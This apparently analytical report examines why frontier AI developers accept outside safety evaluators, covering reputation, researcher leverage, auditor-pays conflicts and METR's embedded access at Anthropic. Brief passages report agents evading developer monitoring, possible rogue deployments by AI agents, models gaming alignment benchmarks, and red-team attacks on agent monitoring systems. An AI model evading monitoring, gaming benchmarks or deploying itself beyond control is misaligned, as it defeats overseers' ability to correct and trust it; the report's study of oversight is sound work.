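Suppose a safety claim brings in $100 million, but being caught making it falsely would cost $1 billion. A careless developer will make the claim if the chance of being caught is 5%, but not if it is 30%. An evaluator with good access can raise that chance, while a careful developer has much less to fear from evaluation. Outside checks then make safety claims more credible, and the revenue from those claims gives careful developers a reason to cooperate with the checks.

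Critics were able to fault Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause because the company had published the promise and then had to publish its removal. This supports the view that public claims create exposure. But the damage was small, at least among investors, and much of it came from having made a promise at all. xAI failed the Index and faced no comparable campaign when SpaceX went public. The reason given in the statement for targeting Anthropic is that it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company".

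If critics punish developers more for breaking promises than for being dangerous, a developer can protect its reputation by promising less. Outside evaluators could correct this by assessing every developer against the same standard, including those that promise nothing. The Index attempts this, but its reviewers cannot examine what a developer refuses to disclose.

### Users, investors and the three questions

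Reputation already influences behaviour. Users switched apps over the Pentagon dispute, developers score higher on the Index for external testing, and Anthropic's lawyers had to think carefully about every sentence on safety in the S-1. There seems to be much less evidence that users or investors reward a developer for giving evaluators access.

The reputational incentive can extend to severe risks, because the public worries about extinction and an S-1 filing has to discuss whatever might destroy the company. But the public and investors depend on someone else to discover such problems. Users can see that Grok makes obscene pictures, but only an insider or an evaluator could report that agents are evading a developer's monitoring.

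Subscribers would struggle to make a developer delay a launch by cancelling. At $20 a month, about 2.7 million of them would have to leave for a year to match the cost of a $650 million delay. Investors have far more power in principle, since a 0.05% fall in the value of a $1.5 trillion company would erase $750 million. But they may well use that power to discourage delays. Mowshowitz reports that when Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth became public, its expected value in prediction markets fell by about 4%, even though traders had anticipated some of the bad news. At the IPO valuation, 4% is $60 billion, and the risk of a similar loss would give a chief executive a reason not to wait for an evaluator.

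## Recruiting and keeping researchers

AI developers need to keep the researchers who build their models. Few people can do this work, and rivals constantly try to hire them. Some of these researchers take the dangers of AI very seriously, so a developer might accept outside evaluators partly to stop them from leaving.

### How much leverage researchers have

The data company Zeki tracks about 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten AI companies (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Far fewer have the experience to train a frontier model. California voids most non-compete clauses, so a researcher in San Francisco can usually leave one developer and start at another straight away.

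In November 2023, OpenAI's staff used their leverage to defeat the board that oversaw the company, after it dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman returned within five days. Many employees probably trusted Altman more than the board, but they also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

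Few disputes unite 90% of a company's staff. Suppose each researcher who quits costs a developer $5 million (an invented figure), including the cost of research delays. Keeping 20 researchers who would otherwise leave is then worth $100 million, which is more than enough to pay for an audit. A launch delay costing $650 million would have to prevent 130 departures to pay for itself. But a researcher who leads an important project could have more influence than dozens of colleagues.

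### Where researchers go, and why

Anthropic has had the highest safety grades and has also been unusually good at attracting and keeping staff. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to calculate how many people were still at each company two years after joining. The people in the sample joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Zeki's newer figures compare the number of researchers and engineers each company hires with the number it loses.

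| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) |

SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

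People write their own LinkedIn profiles and may not keep them up to date. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also cautioned that Anthropic's and OpenAI's short histories made their retention hard to assess. SignalFire's next annual report, published in June 2026 (SignalFire, 2026), does not give retention by developer.

Zeki's ratios of hires to departures partly reflect how fast each company is growing. Zeki reports that research and engineering staff grew at an annual rate of 152% at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. If each company lost 10% of these staff in a year, Anthropic would have to hire about 16 people for every one who left, OpenAI about 11 and DeepMind about 4. Zeki's ratios are further apart than these, so Anthropic probably does keep people better, but much of its lead comes from growing faster.

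Neither dataset records why anyone moved. SignalFire credits Anthropic's culture, the autonomy it gives researchers and the popularity of Claude among programmers. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that colleagues left because of cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they listed. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish research and moved towards building products. Computing power attracts researchers too, but Google has plenty, so a shortage is unlikely to explain DeepMind's losses. Nobody in these accounts mentions external evaluators.

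### What staff asked for in 2024

In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, after both of the team's leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) cites an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also resigned from OpenAI, that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) had left by August.

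These departures evidently worried the company, but it responded internally by creating a Safety and Security Committee with Altman among its leaders, as Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*. It later broke up other safety teams. In August 2026 it split up the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

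Staff had more success over non-disparagement terms, which forbid people to criticise a former employer. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to accept such terms for life or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign. After an outcry inside and outside the company, Altman apologised, and OpenAI released most former employees from the terms and promised not to take back their shares, though they still had to keep the company's secrets.

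The "Right to Warn" letter followed in June. Its 13 signatories, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, objected to broad confidentiality agreements and asked for protection from retaliation, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They also wanted an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. This would have been a kind of external oversight, but the expert organisation would have received warnings from staff instead of testing models. Some of the protection they wanted later became law in California. There seems to be no evidence that the letter changed a developer's terms with evaluators.

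Sometimes researchers who leave become overseers themselves. Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI in October 2024, partly because of limits on what he could publish, according to the newsletter Obsolete. He then founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and was the lead author of the paper that proposed the AALs. Resignations like this can increase the number of outside evaluators, even if they don't make the former employer more willing to give evaluators access.

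### Letters and resignations in 2026

In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter about the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic. They feared that the government would play the companies off against one another, and wanted solidarity among their employees, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people from Google (less than 0.1% of its parent company's workforce) and more than 40 from OpenAI (at least 0.4%) had signed, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). More signatures followed, but OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon on 27 February. Meeting all of the letter's demands would not have given evaluators any more access.

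Many more people signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July. It opened with 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, including 394 from OpenAI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. Such a slowdown would probably need outside verification, but the signatories demanded nothing of their employers.

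The researchers' employers mostly agreed with them. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially backed the statement, according to the consultancy SmarterX. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement is therefore poor evidence that staff forced a company to act, although executives may have supported it partly because so many researchers did.

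Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had a clearer effect on the public debate. He said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account, which Nolan (2026) described as unusual in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

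Altman and Amodei promised evaluators employee-like access within days. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) links the timing to a wave of public alarm about AI. This is the closest case to staff pressure changing a developer's terms with evaluators. But Coxon had urged researchers to "call for different conditions" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), a much broader demand than outside evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face had already put both companies under pressure, so they might have made the same promises without him. The detailed conditions for access came from a coalition of evaluators, not from the companies' staff.

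### The firings at OpenAI

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

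OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but it gave few details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company still needs rules about what its staff may share with an evaluator.

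A week later the three published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026). They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and not to use the firings as an excuse to restrict METR. They also asked it to preserve the ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This is the clearest example of AI researchers pressing for external oversight, but they had already lost their jobs and most of their leverage.

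OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, so it did not abandon embedded evaluation. The letter may have helped by making it more embarrassing to back out. But Altman had made the promise before the firings, and OpenAI had also agreed with the White House to hire auditors.

The firings could still make outside evaluations less informative. METR's study of Anthropic, for example, relied partly on staff interviews. Employees who think they could be fired for speaking frankly will probably say less, even if the evaluator has permission to talk to anyone. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats the dismissals as a warning about relying on self-policing. Koch works with AI whistleblowers and so has a strong interest in the subject, but the risk to evaluations exists even if OpenAI acted in good faith, because staff may hold back if they are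 unsure what they could be fired for saying.

In a similar dispute in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner said OpenAI fired him after he sent the board a memo about weak security, while the company said he had leaked information. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #8* that the firing looked bad for OpenAI if Aschenbrenner's account was true and complete.

### Pay, shares and automation

A developer that can keep researchers with money has less need to keep them by improving oversight. In 2025 Meta tried to recruit researchers from its rivals for a new AI laboratory. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered his employees signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta replied that only a few senior people had received offers near that size. OpenAI responded with retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

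According to OODA Loop, Amodei refused to match Meta's offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues who had not received one, and said that employees were staying anyway. Their staying suggests that they cared about something besides salary, but we can't tell from retention figures whether they stayed for Anthropic's principles or for financial gain. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $60 billion in 2025 to $1.5 trillion at its listing, so staying turned out to be extremely profitable, even after allowing for new shares issued in between.

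Shares also give staff a reason to dislike delays. If a researcher owns $10 million of stock and a late launch lowers the price by 4%, the researcher loses $400,000. Companies usually hand over shares gradually, a process called vesting, so a researcher who is fired or resigns in protest loses any unvested shares. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before.

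Once shares have vested, they can make it easier for a researcher to leave, because someone with several million dollars can afford to resign. Axios notes that other researchers who quit over safety had usually worked for years and presumably kept their stock. OpenAI shortened the vesting period for new employees to compete for staff, but this also lets them leave sooner without giving up much. A stock market listing makes leaving easier still once employees are free to sell.

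Automation could weaken researchers' position more permanently. OpenAI wants AI systems to do a significant fraction of its research by 2028, according to SmarterX. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the company's rate of progress, and in November the company said it had met that threshold, based mainly on what it expected from future models. If models can do most of a researcher's work, a threat to resign will put much less pressure on the developer.

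This had not visibly happened in hiring by mid-2026. SignalFire found that engineering recruitment at 12 large technology companies was 11% below its 2019 level, while their overall recruitment was down 25%. Those figures cover ordinary software companies more than frontier research, and the few people who supervise automated research may become more valuable for a time. But if it did happen, fewer employees would be able to notice a problem and warn outsiders, so external evaluators would be more necessary while staff would be less able to demand them.

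### What the three questions show about staff

Developers compete for researchers, and staff pressure has changed company policy, most clearly on non-disparagement terms. There is much weaker evidence that staff pressure has led to more access for evaluators. In most campaigns, staff have asked for safer conduct, freedom to speak or government action, and there seems to be no public case of a developer expanding an evaluator's access because its own researchers threatened to leave.

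Researchers are better placed than customers, insurers or investors to act on severe risks because they can see models the company has not released and agents that only its staff use. Korbak, for example, had helped investigate why the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor.

Staff could probably delay a launch if enough of the people needed for it refused to work until an evaluator had finished. The 394 OpenAI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* might have been able to do this, depending on their jobs. They would have had to accept losses on their own shares while competitors continued.

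## How independent and how thorough the resulting oversight is

Few customers, insurers or investors can judge how demanding an outside check was, so a developer that only wants the credential gains most from the least demanding check these groups will accept. The developer also often chooses and pays the checker, an arrangement called auditee-pays. Financial audits, bond ratings and factory inspections have worked this way for decades, so they offer some evidence of what goes wrong and what helps.

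### How a company gets an easy check

An auditor that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient even if the client never offers a bribe or asks for leniency, because the client could respond to a harsh report by hiring someone else the following year. Other auditors who see this happen may soften their own reports.

A company can also shop around for a favorable review, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose evaluators disagree about borderline evidence, so that a particular model would fail 80% of honest reviews. A developer that confidentially commissions five independent reviews and publishes only the best has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass. Medical journals addressed a similar problem by refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Evaluators could likewise announce each review when it starts.

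A narrow scope also makes a check easier. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, one on misalignment and one on automated research. Dividing the work this way is reasonable if somebody else covers the rest, but a customer who hears that METR reviewed the report could easily assume METR reviewed all of it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors paid by the companies they audit comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 factories that changed these terms for 233 of them,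 chosen at random, and kept them the same for the other 240.

In the first group, factories no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central fund paid each auditor a flat fee. Independent engineers revisited a sample of factories to repeat the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old terms, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust). Repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new terms, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked in both groups were more truthful under the new terms, so the problem was their incentives more than their characters. Factories audited under the new terms then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation,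 and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most. Gujarat also had a regulator that could close a factory, which meant honest reports could lead to action. A second engineer can check a pollution report by measuring the emissions again, but no instrument can measure whether a model would sabotage its developer's research. An evaluator who slants a judgement on that question is therefore much harder to catch.

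### Bond ratings and a chemical industry badge

Until the 1970s, investors paid rating agencies to judge how likely a borrower was to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging the borrowers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* While only Moody's charged borrowers, it gave the same bonds higher ratings on average than Standard & Poor's did. The difference disappeared once both charged borrowers, because Standard & Poor's began giving higher ratings.

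The damage was far greater in the market for mortgage securities, where a few banks brought the rating agencies a great deal of business and could take it elsewhere. *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by the commission Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Conflicts of interest explain only part of this, because the agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, a mistake an honest rater could have made too.

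Banks knew roughly how the rating agencies' models worked and could design securities that just qualified for a top rating. AI tests can be exploited in a similar way. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training only taught the models to game those benchmarks (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

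The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a different weakness. For years it had neither compulsory outside checks nor clear penalties. American chemical companies adopted its codes of conduct in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster damaged the industry's reputation. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared members with non-members using data on roughly 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later studied the years 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

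Neither study was an experiment, and some companies may have joined because they expected trouble. But a buyer who took the badge as a sign of a cleaner company would have been wrong on average. The industry began requiring independent certification in the 2000s.

### Why Underwriters Laboratories worked

Oversight does not always work badly when companies pay their own auditors. Manufacturers also paid Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test their products, and UL earned a reputation for rigour that lasted for over a century, probably because of several features of its position.

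Fire insurers founded and sponsored Underwriters Laboratories (UL), and they lost money whenever a faulty device burned a building down. UL had few serious rivals for most of the twentieth century, so a manufacturer that failed its tests could not easily find a more lenient laboratory. Failing was also expensive for manufacturers, because local electrical inspectors and large retailers looked for UL's mark. UL's inspectors made unannounced visits to factories to check that goods on the production line still matched the sample that had passed. Electrical fires were common enough that a bad standard soon became obvious.

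This explanation is historical and has no comparison group, so some of these features may have mattered less than they appear to. Frontier AI has few of them. No insurer backs the evaluators, and severe accidents are too rare to show that a test is poor. The nearest equivalent to UL's factory visits is stationing evaluators inside the developer.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic went furthest in this direction on 15 October 2026, when it gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

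Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic would be unable to silence the evaluators. This is true of their conclusions, but Anthropic can still withhold much of the evidence. If it does, METR may say so, and may also say whether a finding depended significantly on the withheld evidence.

These rights have developed quickly. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and judged the redactions justified on balance. In the joint assessment of four developers in early 2026, METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it removed some interesting supporting details without telling readers. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval.

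### The November assessment

METR's 11-week study of Anthropic shows how such an arrangement can work in practice, though it began in August, before Anthropic announced the new terms. Under the older terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The predefined categories in the new terms may prove narrower.

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic controlled the evidence and could decline individual requests. METR still received more information than it had expected, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could start using them. It did not ask to try those models itself.

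METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Readers can follow the part of the argument based on benchmark scores, which alone imply a rate 1.9 times the earlier one. But according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR valued most, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers most need the details of bottlenecks and forecasts to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

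Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, agreed with many of the conclusions. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. This argument is serious if faster AI development is dangerous, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make it too, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart without seeing the evidence. Evaluators are also a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

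In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the study at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

METR's access gave the public information it could not have learned otherwise. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version of the same report, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

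METR also disagreed with Anthropic about what the evidence implied. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, based on its future models. Even when an evaluator is frank, a delay this long gives the public little time to react.

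### The case against METR, and some replies

Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, for reasons beyond the company's ability to revoke METR's access. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

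METR's financial ties to AI developers are another concern. Gyges argues that the free model usage METR accepts from developers is worth millions of dollars. METR's recent funding also includes $10 million indirectly linked to Anthropic. It came from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which got the programme's money from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects, but cannot prove, that Coefficient and RAND expected Coefficient's money to reach METR.

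METR is also small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. The November study used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work.

METR's record is the best reply to the charge of dependence. In May, METR wrote that Anthropic's evidence on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, though METR agreed with the conclusion for other reasons. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In November, it disputed the threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have made these criticisms. But METR has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a valuable model is too dangerous to release, and mild criticism is weak evidence of how it would behave then.

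Cotra gives a more general reply, without naming Gyges: if evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can judge the quality of their work, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. On this view, readers who can check the reasoning do not need to know who an evaluator's friends are. Redaction weakens this argument. As a developer removes more evidence, readers must place more trust in the people who saw it, so those people's friendships and funding matter more.

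METR probably depends on AI developers more for access than for money. It raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could pay for its own model usage, but money could not secure renewed access to Anthropic. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. This gives it a reason to be lenient, much like an auditor who fears losing a client.

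Job offers from developers create another conflict of interest. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the November team, who turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. No similar rule covers AI evaluators, who have few potential employers besides the developers.

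Anthropic compares its arrangement with resident bank examiners, and Gyges rejects the comparison because examiners work for the government and can punish a bank. Both imply that bank supervision works better than it does. In 2012 JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office. Silver-Greenberg and Protess reported in the *New York Times* that about 110 examiners from two agencies worked inside the bank, but none sat in that office. Their legal authority and far larger staff did not help because they were looking elsewhere, so the six evaluators at Anthropic will have to choose their questions very carefully.

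### Other developers, and commercial evaluators

Other developers have conceded less, or have published less about their terms.

| Developer | Known outside access in 2026 | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Six METR staff embedded; a three-week attack on its agent monitoring; several reviews of risk reports | No veto; redactions in set categories under the October terms |
| OpenAI | A three-week attack on its agent monitoring; METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident; agreements with four assessors | In the joint assessment, no veto, but a right to redact non-public information |
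| Google and Meta | METR's joint assessment | As for OpenAI in the joint assessment |
| xAI | Did not take part in the joint assessment | Little public information |

The two monitoring exercises are unusually easy to compare because evaluators attacked the same kind of system for the same length of time. METR reported new vulnerabilities at both companies, and its list of published work includes no such exercise at Google, Meta or xAI. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. An evaluator that leaves after three weeks has to rely on the company's account of the repairs, which is a good practical reason to embed evaluators permanently.

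Deep access alone does not make an evaluation thorough. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Evaluators who test only the model may also miss the effect of the software around it, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

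Commercial evaluators could solve the staffing problem. Accenture employs hundreds of thousands of people and does not depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it sells services based on Anthropic's models. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. An evaluation that damaged Claude's reputation could hurt that business. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Whether Accenture meets that standard depends on how much its consultants earn from Claude and how well it separates them from its evaluators.

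Even a large evaluator can lose its independence from a client that provides little of its revenue. In 2000 Enron paid the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, but the partners in charge of the account depended on it heavily, and Andersen approved financial statements that were badly misleading. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Developers and evaluators could adopt the same rule by contract.

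### Four remedies

An independent body could assign evaluators, as in Gujarat. Anthropic would then be unable to punish METR for criticism by inviting a friendlier evaluator. This is the only remedy that directly addresses evaluators' dependence on developers for access, and it would also stop developers from shopping around for lenient evaluators. But few organisations can evaluate a frontier model in depth, and random assignment is of limited use with only three to choose from. Developers may also resist. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to some securities, but the final law only required a study, and regulators never set up the board.

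With pooled funding, the developer being audited doesn't pay its auditor directly. If five developers each paid $10 million a year into a common fund, it could pay for several AAL-3 audits, and Anthropic's share would be about 0.015% of its annualised revenue in July 2026. If the developers set the fund's budget, they could cut it after a harsh report. Donations avoid this problem but raise the one Gyges describes, that donors may have their own stake in a developer. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Pooling would not have changed much in the November study because Anthropic paid METR no fee.

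Under compulsory insurance, which Weil favours, insurers would do the checking. The early history of Underwriters Laboratories (UL) supports this idea for frequent accidents, but not for catastrophes that would bankrupt the insurer.

The last remedy is to inspect the auditors' work. Since 2003 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has inspected American accountancy firms by re-examining a selection of their audits. It found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The board picks risky audits, so the typical one is probably better, but the figures are still alarming for a profession with a century of practice and settled standards. Inspection does seem to help. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with others whose governments kept it out. The auditors open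 to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more doubts about whether those clients would survive.

AI evaluation could start smaller. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accountancy firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest, which METR could do without anyone's permission. A second evaluator, perhaps at UK AISI or CAISI, could also read the unredacted version of a study like the one in November and report whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions. This would work like the repeat measurements in Gujarat and would reveal no secrets to competitors. Anthropic would have to trust one more group of outsiders, but it could no longer argue that commercial secrecy prevents anyone from checking METR's work.

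## What explains the growth of cooperation from 2023 to 2026

When METR ran its pilots on GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, it had no right to publish what it found. By October 2026 it had six people working inside Anthropic. Developers also became much richer over those years, but that is weak evidence that money made them more open, because almost everything about AI grew in the same period, including the dangers and the number of laws. The dates on which developers increased or withdrew cooperation, and the differences between companies, are better evidence of the cause.

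### Four years of concessions and retreats

Anthropic's revenue is one measure of the rising stakes. OpenAI's valuation rose similarly, from about $86 billion in late 2023 to $730 billion in early 2026.

| Period | Anthropic's annual revenue rate | Concessions | Shortfalls and retreats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $100 million at year end | METR's pilots; a promise to the White House of outside testing | Non-disclosure agreements |
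| 2024 | About $1 billion at year end | Government institutes test some models before release | Little access for METR early in the year |
| 2025 | About $9 billion at year end | METR reads an unredacted Anthropic risk report | Late or missing safety documents at Google, OpenAI and xAI |
| First half of 2026 | Nearly $20 billion early in the year | METR's joint assessment of four developers | Anthropic drops its promise to pause |
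| Second half of 2026 | More than $65 billion in July | Embedded evaluators; the White House accord | Heavy redactions in METR's November study |

In July 2023 seven companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, promised the White House that outside experts would help test their models before release. Yet METR seems to have had no special access to a new model for most of the following year. Google DeepMind was a partial exception, giving several outside groups an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks and letting them turn down its safety filters. Anthropic said working with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support, which a young company may have been reluctant to spare.

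Access improved later in 2024, when the British and American government institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Cooperation was mixed in 2025. Google published the safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI completed its safety framework six months after the deadline it had accepted at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, according to Gallagher.

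### Two opposite moves in February 2026

On 16 February 2026 METR began a joint assessment, which it published in May as the *Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. After weighing the AI agents' means, motive and opportunity, METR concluded that any rogue deployment the agents started would not yet be very hard to stop, but it expected that to change substantially within months.

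METR had more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in any of its earlier evaluations. It also made participation fairly comfortable for companies by letting them withdraw silently, trying not to invite comparisons between them, and sometimes leaving out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

In the same month, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause, the strongest safety promise any frontier developer had made. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

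That month, OpenAI and Google both acted in ways their own rules may not have allowed. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording of its rules was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that can also act independently over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.

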